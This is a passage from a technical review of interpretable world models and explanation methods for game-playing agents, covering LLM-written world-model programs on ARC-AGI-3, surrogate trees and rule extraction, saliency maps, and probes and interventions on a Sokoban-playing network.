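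A person can find mistakes in such code by reading it. According to the game description, the agent cannot share a cell with any object. But in the published BabyAI program, the code for moving forward checks only for walls and doors, so it predicts that the agent can walk onto a key. Nothing would prompt the language model to correct this until the agent tried to move onto a key and the prediction failed.

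### Schema

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, give the language model more control. Schema is a harness, meaning software that surrounds a language model and supplies it with tools and storage. TheoryCoder-2 follows a fixed procedure, whereas in Schema the language model decides when to revise its program, what to investigate and how to search. It has four kinds of tool:

1. **Writing.** The model writes a program that takes the current observation, an action and some stored information, and predicts the next observation. The stored information covers facts that are no longer visible, so it can do the job of an invented predicate such as HasType2.
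2. **Checking.** The harness replays the recorded history through the program and lists every prediction that was wrong. In one game, the program got 138 of 139 transitions right, and the model used the mismatch to correct it.
3. **Planning.** The model chooses a target, such as finishing the level or reaching a place where it can test an uncertain rule. A search inside the program then looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the target, without using any real moves.
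4. **Acting.** The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and compares each result with the prediction. At the first mismatch, it discards the rest of the plan and returns control to the model.

The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of visual puzzle games on grids of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how efficiently it completes them compared with people playing for the first time. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline on a level earns a quarter of the credit for that level.

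On the 25 public games, the language model Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% with Schema and 58.7% in Claude Code, an ordinary coding tool where it could also keep notes and run programs. It finished all 25 games with Schema, using 57% as many actions as the human baseline, and 14 games in Claude Code. Three other model configurations gained 34 to 41 percentage points with Schema.

### How much the program contributes

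Zeng and colleagues removed the parts one at a time to see which mattered. They ran these tests with a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, on the ten public games that took people the most actions.

| Version | Score on ten hard games |
|---|---|
| Full Schema | 72.9% |
| Without checking against the history | 62.3% |
| Without planning tools | 59.2% |
| Prose notes in place of a program | 58.8% |
| Without stopping at wrong predictions | 52.4% |

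Replacing the program with prose lowered performance by 14 points. Keeping the program but not stopping when its predictions were wrong lowered performance even more, so code is not much use to an agent that continues after its predictions fail.

These differences are less certain than they look. In the main test, the same model averaged 84.8% on the same ten games, 12 points more than full Schema's score in the table. The smaller test's limit of 2,000 actions per game doesn't explain the gap, because the model cleared all its levels on those games within that limit in the main test. Chance or some other setting can therefore shift the score by nearly as much as replacing the program with prose.

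The recorded games give clearer evidence of how each part helps. In one, the player moves shapes and mirrors so that the reflections cover a target. Without the check against the history, the model changed its program to fix a problem on the third level, and the number of first-level transitions it predicted correctly fell from all 16 recorded to one. A reader of the new program might well have approved the change, since the new errors were only in old cases.

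In another game, the player has limited energy and can refuel at yellow stations. The model treated the stations as reusable and planned 43 actions that relied on returning to one. On the first action, the station disappeared when the player left it, which showed that the plan was based on a wrong assumption. Without the rule to stop when a prediction is wrong, the agent carried out the other 42 actions and ran out of energy.

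Planning tools helped even when the program had made no errors. On one level, the version without them started with a program that matched all 252 recorded transitions, but the language model worked out the route by itself and took 233 actions, while full Schema took 65.

Schema also helped a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules. At medium reasoning effort, the model won an average of 19.3 of the 21 public games with Schema and 8.7 without it. At maximum effort, the averages were closer, at 20.3 with Schema and 18.0 without it.

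Long games make the program harder to read. In MazeBench, a world of 256 connected rooms, Schema's program had grown to 2,012 lines, not counting comments, after about 20,000 actions. A version that kept its knowledge in prose had 6,133 lines of notes by then. The program was well organised. About 25,000 actions after the model learned how a player slides on ice, it used the same code in a new ice maze without changing any existing function. A person would still need a long time to check 2,000 lines, though they could run any part that looked doubtful.

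### OPINE-World and the choice of experiments

A program can match the entire history and still be wrong if the agent has never tried the action that would expose the mistake. *OPINE-WORLD* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes a system, also tested on ARC-AGI-3, that looks for such gaps in the agent's experience. The system keeps written hypotheses and a table of counts alongside its Python program. The table records what happened each time the agent tried a given action on a given type of object in a given context.

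From the counts, OPINE-World estimates the probability q of each outcome, adding one imaginary observation of every possible outcome so that rare cases remain uncertain. It then calculates a normalised entropy:

uncertainty = −Σ q log q / log m

Here m is the number of possible outcomes. The value is 1 if all outcomes are equally likely and approaches 0 as one becomes certain. The games are deterministic, so mixed outcomes mean either that the agent has too little evidence or that its description omits something that affects the outcome. OPINE-World uses the language model to look for a distinction that would separate the outcomes in the most uncertain cases.

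In the invented record for the item-picking task, 12 of 60 moves onto a type 3 item succeeded, which gives an uncertainty of 0.74. If the agent splits the attempts by whether it had already collected a type 2 item, one group contains the 12 successes and the other the 48 failures. The uncertainty falls to 0.37 in the first group and 0.14 in the second. Demin and Ponomaryov's test finds the same distinction, but OPINE-World can look for distinctions in any effect, including effects unrelated to the goal, and it directs the agent to try what it has rarely tested.

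With Claude Opus 4.8, OPINE-World scored 78.4% on the public games and finished 20 of the 25. Without the table of counts, it scored 58.2% and finished 12. In several of the failures, the agent repeated familiar sequences without testing an interaction it needed. Adding random exploration did not solve the problem. In a separate test on one difficult game, keeping the written hypotheses reduced the number of actions and tokens the agent needed early on. Prose seems useful alongside a program, for ideas too vague to write as code, although it was a poor substitute for one in Schema.

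### PatchWorld and learning from old logs

*PatchWorld* (Bai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) starts from a fixed set of text logs, so the agent cannot run new experiments while it learns. Many programs fit the same logs, including a simple lookup table that would be useless in a new situation. The language model therefore writes a program from one part of the logs, and the system accepts a repair only if the repaired program replays a separate part better.

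The environments also hide information. In the word game Wordle, for example, the player never sees the target word. A PatchWorld program keeps a "belief", such as the list of words that are still possible. It predicts how an action will change this belief, then corrects the belief after the environment responds.

Bai and colleagues tested the programs in seven environments, including mazes, household tasks and online shopping. A language model proposed actions, the program predicted the result of each, and a language model then chose one of the actions. The average success rate was 76.4%, compared with 74.4% for a language model that did not look ahead. When another language model made the predictions, the rate was 75.7%, and each task used about 64,000 extra tokens. In one set of household tasks, however, the agent with the program succeeded in only 6% of attempts, compared with 17.5% for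 the agent that did not look ahead.

More accurate predictions did not always make agents more successful. Adding a table of remembered responses raised the average replay score, which measures how closely predictions match the real text, from 0.57 to 0.69, but lowered the success rate to 72.9%. A neural network trained to predict the text had a replay score of 0.85, but agents using it succeeded only 63.5% of the time. Much of the text is the same whatever the agent does, so a model can reproduce it well and still fail to distinguish good actions from bad ones. A high replay score is therefore weak evidence that a world model is useful for planning.

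### High scores without a readable program

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). It used a "provider adapter", a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). In the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to the benchmark's organisers, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

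The adapted setup does not require or provide an executable world model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses long conversations. The earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the adapted one. It could run its own code only in a third setup, PRO-LONG, where it wrote separate programs for mazes, combat and moving patrols.

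Four results for another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, show how the setup affects its performance on the 25 public games. The first two come from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) and the other two from Zeng and colleagues.

| Setup for GPT-5.6 Sol | What the model can use | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Recent moves and brief notes | 13.3% |
| Adapted | Its earlier hidden reasoning and summaries of long conversations | 38.3% |
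| Codex, a coding tool | Lasting notes and the ability to run code | 62.3% |
| Schema | A program with checking, planning and verified action | 96.7% |

An explicit program made a large difference for this model. GPT-6 Astra, released about two months later, came close to a perfect score without one, although on a different set of games. High scores on ARC-AGI-3 therefore no longer require a world model that people can run, and the reason to have one is now more that people can check it.

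The notes GPT-6 Astra kept are partly readable. ARC Prize gives the example "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for changing the lengths of two coloured mechanisms. A person can decode this while looking at the game, but cannot check it by replaying the game's history, as they could with a program. Even the benchmark's organisers cannot see the model's hidden reasoning.

### A readable program with an opaque author

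The table shows how much of each agent's decisions depends on a language model.

| Agent | World model | Choice of subgoal or target | Choice of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demin and Ponomaryov | Rules with counted probabilities | Statistical test on the record | Highest-ranked rule chain |
| TheoryCoder-2 | Code by a language model | Planner, using abstract actions by a language model | Search in the code |
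| Schema | Code by a language model | Language model | Search in the code, or the language model directly |
| OPINE-World | Code by a language model, with a table of counts | Language model, partly guided by the counts | Search in the code or exploration by a language model |
| PatchWorld | Code by a language model | No explicit subgoals | Language model, after seeing the code's predictions |

TheoryCoder-2 comes closest of the four newer agents to being interpretable by construction. Once its files exist, a person can run the planner and the search and get the same moves. In Schema, a person can check that a plan leads to its target according to the program, but can't check the language model's reason for choosing that target. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, welcomes that model's use of symbolic world models but complains that outsiders know little about how the system works.

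It may not matter that a language model wrote a program if the program passes its tests, since people also rely on software written by strangers whose thoughts they cannot inspect. But a replay tests the program only on what has already happened, and Courtis and colleagues acknowledge that it guarantees nothing about objects the agent has never visited.

In one of the DiG-bench games, a program with the wrong rule could have passed the replay. The agent has to find a hidden rule that accepts some strings of the letters a to d and rejects others. After 12 practice questions, Schema's program contained the correct rule, that a string must have more a's than b's, and it answered all eight quiz questions correctly. But the same 12 answers also fit a different rule, that a string must contain an a and have unequal numbers of a's and b's. A program with this rule would have got two of the eight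 quiz questions wrong. Both rules are short and easy to read, but reading them would not have shown which was correct.

It can also be hard to see how little evidence supports a program. If Demin and Ponomaryov's agent has never tried an action in some situation, the corresponding rule has no probability, so readers can see the gap. A Python function usually returns an answer for every situation, whether that answer is based on a thousand observations or on the language model's guess. The reusable refuelling stations were one such guess. Recording how many observed transitions used each line of the program would show readers which parts the agent had never tested.

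## Explaining an opaque policy from its behaviour

A neural network that has learned to play a game comes with no rules or program to read, but people can show it different situations, record its actions and look for a pattern. Post-hoc explanation methods turn such records into a heat map, a set of rules, or a list of nearby situations in which the network would act differently. These methods work on existing agents without changing them, but their explanations can be wrong.

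### Saliency maps

A saliency map takes a single game screen and marks the regions that most affect the network's output. Some methods calculate how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. Others blur small patches of the screen or paint over whole objects with the background colour. If blurring a key changes the network's ratings of its possible actions, the key appears bright on the map. The map doesn't show whether the agent is heading for the key, avoiding it, or using it as a landmark.

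Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers interpret saliency maps and found 46 claims that used them as evidence in 11 reinforcement learning papers. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three had support from further experiments. One claim was that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy, and it is hard to think of an observation that would disprove this.

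They then tested three claims of this kind on agents trained to play the Atari games Breakout and Amidar. They used versions of the games in which they could move objects directly, so the altered screens still showed possible game situations.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Saliency maps often highlight a gap, or tunnel, in the wall of bricks, and a popular interpretation is that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlight should follow the tunnel when it moves. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the highlight became weaker on the left and stronger on the right. The highlight still depended on location when they also moved the ball and paddle.

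In Amidar, a game resembling Pac-Man, the maps highlighted the score displayed on the screen. The researchers replaced the score with false numbers in four ways, such as freezing it or changing it at random. Each change affected how much reward the agent earned, but the brightness of the score on the map hardly changed. The correlation between the effect on reward and the effect on brightness ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. The map correctly showed that the score influenced the agent, but not which changes would reduce its reward the most.

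The third claim was that the Amidar agent watches for nearby enemies, because enemies seemed brighter on the saliency map when they were close. Over 1,000 frames, brightness did not vary consistently with distance, and moving the enemies had almost no effect. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but cannot confirm them. They tested only two games and one training algorithm, but the tunnel example they tested was among the best-known explanations in the field.

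### VIPER

A surrogate policy is a more definite explanation than a heat map because it specifies an action for every situation. However, a decision tree fitted only to recordings of the network will make some mistakes, and these can lead to situations that the network never encountered. The tree has no examples of those situations, so it makes more mistakes.

An older method called DAgger addresses this by letting the surrogate play and labelling the situations it reaches with the network's actions. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, extended it into VIPER, which also considers how much each decision matters:

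1. The network plays several games, and VIPER records its action in each state.
2. VIPER draws a sample from the record. States in which a bad action would be costly appear more often.
3. It fits a decision tree to the sample.
4. The tree plays several games. VIPER adds the states it reached to the record, with the action the network would have taken in each.
5. VIPER repeats steps 2 to 4 and keeps the best tree.

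The weight of a state in the sample is

weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(s) is the expected return if the network acts as usual from state s, and min Q(s, a) is the expected return if it starts with the worst available action. The weight is the difference between them. Suppose V(s) is 0.9 both in a corridor and beside a cliff. In the corridor, the worst action wastes a little time and reduces the return to 0.85, so the weight is 0.05. Beside the cliff, the worst action reduces the return to 0, so the weight is 0.9. The cliff state is 18 times as likely as the corridor state to appear in the sample.

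In the Atari game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that matched the network's perfect score of 21. A DAgger tree needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. Both trees were at most 16 levels deep, so a person could trace any single decision by answering at most 16 questions. Even the smaller tree is too large to take in as a whole, though. The trees used the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, whereas the network worked from images, so the trees describe its behaviour with variables that the network may not compute.

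*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees are not always the best possible for their size, which is one reason to optimise trees directly. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that the extracted policy performs poorly if the tree cannot approximate the network well.

VIPER's main purpose was to produce policies that a computer could check. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified Pong in which the player only has to keep the ball in play. The tree got a perfect score in 50 test games. An automatic checker then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. The researchers added one decision at the top of the tree to correct this, and the checker proved that the new version never loses.

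The original network did not make this mistake. It may have made others, but the researchers had no way of knowing. The proof applies only to the corrected tree. It is valuable to someone who uses the tree in place of the network, but it does not show whether the network is safe.

### How high fidelity can mislead

Fidelity, the rate at which a surrogate agrees with the network, treats every disagreement as equally serious, which can hide a fatal error.

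Suppose a network moves an agent left through 19 cells of a corridor, then down through a hatch in the 20th cell to reach the goal. A surrogate policy with the single rule "always move left" agrees with the network in 19 of the 20 cells, so its fidelity is 95%. But it moves the agent past the hatch and into a pit, so the agent never reaches the goal.

VIPER weights each cell by how much the worst action there would lower the return. In each of the first 19 cells, that action is a step to the right, which wastes two steps and lowers the return by 0.02. At the hatch, it is walking into the pit, which lowers the return by 1. The surrogate is correct in the first 19 cells but wrong at the hatch, so it matches 19 × 0.02 = 0.38 of a total weight of 1.38, a weighted agreement of only 28%.

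Bastani and colleagues prove a more extreme result for a similar corridor with a slightly smaller prize at the opposite end. A policy that always heads for the smaller prize disagrees with the network almost everywhere but earns nearly as much. It would be a good replacement for the network but would explain it poorly, because it walks in the opposite direction. A surrogate can match either the network's score or its behaviour without matching the other.

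Fidelity also depends on which states a researcher counts. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) fitted rules to networks that land a simulated spacecraft, using only states from the networks' own flights. More detailed rules agreed with the networks more often, but the rules crashed the spacecraft at every level of detail. Their returns were between −467 and −240, compared with 221 for the networks. Adding states that the rules themselves reached to the fitting data, as VIPER does with trees, raised the return of the most detailed rules to 155.

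### Extracting a Prolog program

Garrido-Merchán had better results in discrete environments. The method converts a network into a program in Prolog, a language for writing and running logical rules. The first test was KeyDoor, a small grid world in which the agent has to pick up a key in one room, open a door and reach a goal in the next room. It has 16,944 reachable states, few enough to check them all:

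1. The method records the network's most probable action in every reachable state.
2. It builds an ordered list of rules, adding up to three conditions to each so that it covers many states where the network takes the same action and few where it does not. The first rule that applies determines the action.
3. It tries adding, removing and reordering rules, and keeps a change only if it raises the exact return.

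One of the finished programs begins with these rules:

- If there is a clear path to the goal, follow it.
- If the agent is standing on the key, the door is closed and the goal is in the other room, pick up the key.
- If there is a clear path to the key, follow it.
- If the agent is next to the door and carrying the key, open the door.
- If the agent is carrying the key, walk to the door.

The first rule does not apply until the door is open, so the program fetches the key, opens the door and then goes to the goal. Three more rules cover the remaining situations.

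Garrido-Merchán trained 15 networks until they performed well and extracted a program from each. All 15 programs played optimally before the third stage made any changes. They disagreed with the networks about 5% of the time, with each state weighted by how often the network visits it. A general formula limits how much return such disagreement could cost:

maximum loss = 2Rε / (1 − γ)²

Here R is the largest possible reward or penalty in one step, ε is the rate of disagreement and γ is the discount factor. In KeyDoor, R and γ are both 0.99, so the limit is 2 × 0.99 × 0.05 / 0.01² = 990, which is useless in a game where the best possible return is 0.81. Garrido-Merchán also calculated a limit from how much each disagreement actually lowers or raises the return. This gave 0.073, which was the exact difference, in the programs' favour. The 5% disagreement consisted of improvements in KeyDoor,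 whereas in the corridor it was fatal.

The results were different for 15 networks whose training had stopped early. The first programs extracted from them had a typical return of 0.60. After the third stage, 14 of the 15 programs played optimally and the other came very close, but they agreed with the networks only about 71% of the time. The edited programs explain little about why a half-trained network fails, because the editing removes the network's mistakes.

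A second test used DoorKey, a similar task from MiniGrid. Garrido-Merchán extracted policies from networks trained on an 8 by 8 grid and tested them on other sizes without further training. Some of the trees used the same relational terms as the Prolog programs, such as "facing the key", while others used the row and column of each object. The table gives the average return over the middle half of 15 runs.

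| Policy | Typical size | 6 by 6 | 8 by 8 | 16 by 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 12,038 parameters | 0.950 | 0.966 | 0.978 |
| Prolog program | 9 rules | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.988 |
| Ordinary tree, relational | 17 leaves | 0.948 | 0.968 | 0.968 |
| VIPER tree, relational | 14 leaves | 0.947 | 0.969 | 0.979 |
| Ordinary tree, coordinates | 359 leaves | 0 | 0.612 | 0 |
| VIPER tree, coordinates | 387 leaves | 0 | 0.505 | 0 |

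The vocabulary mattered far more than the choice between trees and Prolog. A tree that refers to "column 5" cannot describe what the network does on a grid of another size, even though the network still plays well there. The Prolog programs transferred as well as the relational trees, although they agreed with the networks in about 91% of states on the training grid, compared with 99% for the trees.

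A person had to supply this vocabulary. One of its terms runs a complete search of the grid and returns the next move on the shortest route to the key, door or goal. A single word in the program therefore stands for much of the difficult part of the task. The experiment does not show that the network performs a similar search.

### Learning rules from recorded behaviour

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) extracts rules from recordings of an agent's actions and does not require every state to be known. A person supplies predicates that describe the situations and actions. ILASP, which ISA also uses to find its state machines, then searches for the shortest set of rules that accounts for the recorded actions.

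The researchers used a traffic intersection as a running example and ran their main experiments in two multi-agent environments. In one, RWARE, two agents deliver requested shelves on an 11 by 10 warehouse grid. Under a typical rule, an agent moves forward if it is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north.

To measure how well the rules describe an agent, Veronese and colleagues define an activation rate. Among the times the agent took a given action, this is the share in which the rules also recommended it. In RWARE, the overall rate rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end, so the rules still failed to account for most of what the agents did.

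The rules did much better for some actions than others. The rate for loading a shelf rose considerably during training, while the rates for moving and turning barely changed. Veronese and colleagues suggest that movements are harder to capture because an agent can combine them in different ways, such as turning left three times instead of right once. The vocabulary may also contribute, since it has no predicate for the direction an agent faces. Unless "north" means straight ahead, the rules cannot distinguish an agent that should move forward from one that should turn first.

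The loading rules also remained fairly reliable in larger warehouses and in those with fewer requested shelves, so they are the best candidates for reuse.

The activation rate accounts for actions that the rules miss but not for actions they wrongly recommend, so a rule that always recommended loading would have a perfect rate for loading. ILASP's search discourages such rules, but readers also need a figure for wrong recommendations.

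Comparing rules from different stages of training can reveal changes that the reward does not show. In both environments, the agents' rules kept changing after their rewards levelled off. In the second environment, two agents guard a target against an opponent. The guards had the same goal, but the actions in their rules differed from each other almost as much as a guard's differed from the opponent's, probably because each guard covered a different location.

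### STACHE

A person investigating one strange action may not need an account of the whole policy. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) describes a method for finding how much the situation can change without altering the action, and the smallest change that would alter it. Saulières notes that explanations based on such changes are still uncommon in reinforcement learning.

STACHE describes each state by a list of features. Changing a number by one, or replacing a category with another, counts as one unit of distance. The search then works as follows:

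1. It starts from the state in question and records the network's action.
2. It makes every possible one-unit change and checks the network's action in each new state.
3. If the action is the same, it adds the state to the "robustness region" and explores that state's neighbours in the same way.
4. If the action is different, it records the state as part of the boundary and does not search beyond it.
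5. When no states are left to explore, the boundary states closest to the start show the smallest changes that alter the action.

The result contains no approximation, because every entry comes directly from the network. Elashkin and Grumberg tested it in the Taxi Domain on networks at three stages of training. In one state, the taxi is at the passenger's location and should pick the passenger up. The untrained network selected a move into a wall, and its robustness region contained nine states with no obvious connection. The half-trained and fully trained networks both selected the pickup, with a region of three states that differed only in the destination. Moving the taxi or the passenger changed the action, but changing the destination usually didn't. This makes sense because the destination doesn't matter until the passenger is in the taxi.

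In a second state, the taxi had to drive to the passenger. The half-trained network went the wrong way, and any one-unit change altered its action, so the region contained only the original state. The fully trained network went the right way, and its region contained 125 states. As training progressed, the region shrank for an action that requires precise conditions and grew for one that is correct in many places.

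The researchers also examined a network in an empty 6 by 6 room from MiniGrid. One decision to move forward had a region of 16 states, and another had a region of only two. They describe the second decision as brittle, and it may well be, but a small region can also be harmless if two actions are equally good and the network switches between them.

The method takes a long time to search a large region, although Elashkin and Grumberg provide a shorter version that stops once it has found the closest changes. The region can include states that would never occur in practice. The region's meaning also depends on the features people choose, and using single pixels as features would make the results hard to interpret.

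The choice of features matters especially for subgoals. In the item-picking task, for example, an agent between a type 2 item and a type 3 item should turn towards the type 3 item only if it has already collected a type 2 item. If the list of features contains only current sensor readings, STACHE can't reveal this dependence. If someone adds "has collected type 2" to the list, STACHE can show that changing this one feature reverses the turn, but whoever adds it has already identified the event that matters.

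### Subgoals and the limits of behaviour

The table compares the methods by what they need, what they produce and whether they reveal subgoals.

| Method | Input | Output | Match with the network | Subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | One screen and the network's output | Heat map | Exact for the altered screens, but the interpretation is a guess | None |
| VIPER | The network's actions and estimated returns | Decision tree | Approximate | None named |
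| Veronese and colleagues | Recorded actions and supplied predicates | Rules for each action | Approximate | Only hints, such as "requested shelf to the north" |
| Garrido-Merchán | The network's actions and supplied predicates | Prolog program | Approximate, with an exact measure of the difference in small worlds | Order of key, door and goal |
| STACHE | The network's actions around one state | Region and smallest changes | Exact | None |

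In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) explain stretches of behaviour instead of single actions. They group similar stretches of movement by simulated robots, then train new policies, leaving out one group each time, to see how the results change. A group might correspond to "long leaps", which is a style of movement rather than a subgoal.

Garrido-Merchán's programs come closest to a subgoal hierarchy, but the names "key", "door" and "goal" were in the vocabulary from the start. The method found the order in which the agent deals with them, but did not show that the network internally represents getting the key as a goal. A network that had memorised this network's action in each of the 16,944 states would produce the same program. STACHE could not distinguish the two networks either, despite being exact, because it also uses only their actions.

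*Interpreting Deep Q-Networks* (Pawlicki, Dobies et al., 2024) compares agents that play Wumpus World, a grid game in which the agent has to find gold and escape while avoiding a monster and hidden pits. The agent feels a breeze when it is next to a pit. The researchers wrote one agent in Prolog, so its mechanism is known, and trained three neural networks. They then fitted a decision tree to each agent's actions. The agents had similar success rates, but the rules in their trees only partly overlapped.

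The Prolog agent keeps a map of where the pits might be and reasons by elimination. If it detects a breeze and has ruled out every neighbouring cell but one, it infers that the pit is in the remaining cell. The tree fitted to its behaviour receives only the agent's perceptions, not the map, so it can link a breeze to a turn but cannot represent the deduction that led the agent to turn.

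## Finding plans and subgoals inside a trained network

A second group of post-hoc methods searches a network's activations for plans and subgoals. Activations are the numbers a network computes while processing a particular input. They might show whether the network works out a route or has memorised its moves, which its behaviour alone can't show.

### Probes and interventions

A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a fact from a network's activations. For each possible answer k, it calculates

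score(k) = wₖ · g

where g is the list of activations and wₖ is a list of weights for that answer. The probe then gives the answer with the highest score. Researchers train it on cases where they know the right answer. In the item-picking task, for example, they could record a network's activations at many steps, label each step by whether the agent had already collected a type 2 item, and test the trained probe on new steps.

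An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. The probe may have calculated the answer itself, for example from a copy of the input that the network passes along. Researchers guard against this by keeping the probe simple and comparing it with one that receives only the raw input.

The information may also be present but have no effect on the agent's behaviour. Suppose one activation is 1 whenever the agent is about to turn right, and the choice of action depends on it. Another activation is an exact copy that no later part of the network uses. A probe would predict the turn perfectly from either one. Setting the original to 0 would change the agent's action, while setting the copy to 0 would do nothing. Changing an activation in this way is called a causal intervention, and it tests whether the network's behaviour depends on the information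 the probe found.

### Routes on a Sokoban board

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) applied both tools to a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 by 8 grid. The agent can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible. The network is model-free and has no built-in search procedure. After 250 million training steps, it solved 97.3% of new levels.

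The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square, so its memory has the same layout as the puzzle. It updates each square's numbers mainly from the numbers at that square and its immediate neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the grid. Before each move, it runs through all three layers three times, and its memory carries over to the next move.

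Bush and colleagues guessed that the network might store, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values (up, down, left, right and never). A probe for either direction that receives only the 32 numbers for one square in one layer therefore needs 32 × 5 = 160 weights.

"Never" is correct for most squares, so a probe that always gave that answer would usually be right. The researchers therefore used macro F1, which scores each of the five answers separately from 0 to 1 and takes the average. Probes on the second layer scored 0.93 for box movements and 0.86 for agent movements, while probes given the square's raw contents scored 0.25 and 0.23. Giving the probes the eight neighbouring squares as well roughly doubled the raw-input scores but raised the second-layer scores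 only to 0.95 and 0.89. The network therefore seems to store most of its plan for a square at that square.

When the researchers drew the answers as arrows on the grid, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network usually corrected mistakes, such as a missing arrow, within a few moves. In some levels it first planned to push two boxes to the same target, then redirected one of them. In others it dropped a short route that would have blocked its own way and planned a longer one.

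The network apparently stores its plan as a map of routes rather than a list of moves. If it stored a list, a probe should be able to predict the agent's action two, five or ten steps ahead. Bush and colleagues gave such probes a whole layer's memory, but the probes did not do much better than ones that received only the raw puzzle.

The plans also improved with time. When the researchers held the agent still for its first five steps, the probes' predictions grew more accurate over the 15 extra runs through the layers. In another test, they built levels where the obvious first push would block a corridor that had another box at its far end. The agent solved at least half of these levels without extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three extra steps to do so when it was 14 squares long. This is consistent with the network extending a route backwards along the corridor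 until it reaches the entrance.

### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues then tested whether the agent follows these plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. In some levels the choice was about the agent's own path, and in others about the path of a box. To change the plan, they added a probe's weights for an answer to the activations of a square:

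g′ = g + wₖ

They added "never" along the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random weights of similar size. The table shows each layer's probe scores and success rates, with 200 levels of each type.

| Layer | Agent probe score | Agent took long route | With random weights | Box probe score | Box took long route | With random weights |
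|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 0.87 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 0.86 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 0.93 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 0.87 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained weights changed the agent's route far more often than the random ones, which is good evidence that its behaviour depends on the plan. But the random weights still worked in nearly a third of cases in most layers, so a success rate of 56% is less impressive than it looks on its own. Results also varied greatly between random sets.

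The most accurate probe did not always give the most effective intervention. For boxes, probes were most accurate in the second layer, but interventions worked best in the third. The gap was clearer in a nine-layer version of the network, where box probes were more accurate in the eighth layer than in the sixth, but interventions worked much better in the sixth. Bush and colleagues suggest that several layers represent the box plan but only the sixth can alter it. If so, the eighth layer's representation resembles the unused copy in the earlier example.

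Interventions could also correct the agent's mistakes. Without extra time, the agent solved none of 200 levels with a corridor that it normally blocked. Adding an arrow that pointed into the corridor, or one that moved the nearby box out of the way, let it solve levels it had failed.

### How the network builds a route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), explains how a separate network of the same design builds its plans. This network was trained on 2 billion steps and has 96 channels, 32 in each layer. Each channel is a map with one number per square. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and could read much of the plan without a probe. For example, a high value on a square in one channel means that the agent will push a box down from there.

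They classified 59 channels as representing the planned paths of boxes, the agent or both. Another 16 represent the next action or the positions of objects, and 21 have no clear meaning. When they erased what the 59 path channels had carried over from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 41.3% when they did this to 37 path channels chosen at random, and by 10.5% when they did it to the 37 other channels.

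The network's weights show how a path grows. Suppose a box has to move six squares to the right, which takes a "right" value on six squares in a row. In simplified form:

1. The network puts a "right" value on the box's square and another on the square just before the target.
2. Each time it updates its memory, the path grows by one square at both ends. After two more updates, the two halves meet. A path growing only from the box would need five.
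3. If a path runs into a wall, the wall produces a negative value, which spreads back along the path and erases it.
4. When two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

The weights for extending a path straight ahead are larger than those for turning, so the network tends to turn only when it can't go straight. Some channels represent moves due within about ten steps and others represent later ones, so the network can plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

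Taufeeque and colleagues tested the erasing mechanism on moves where part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. Making the negative value positive prevented the weakening in 85% of cases in the long-term channels, but only 49% in the short-term ones. They think negative values in the short-term channels also serve other purposes, such as settling competition between directions.

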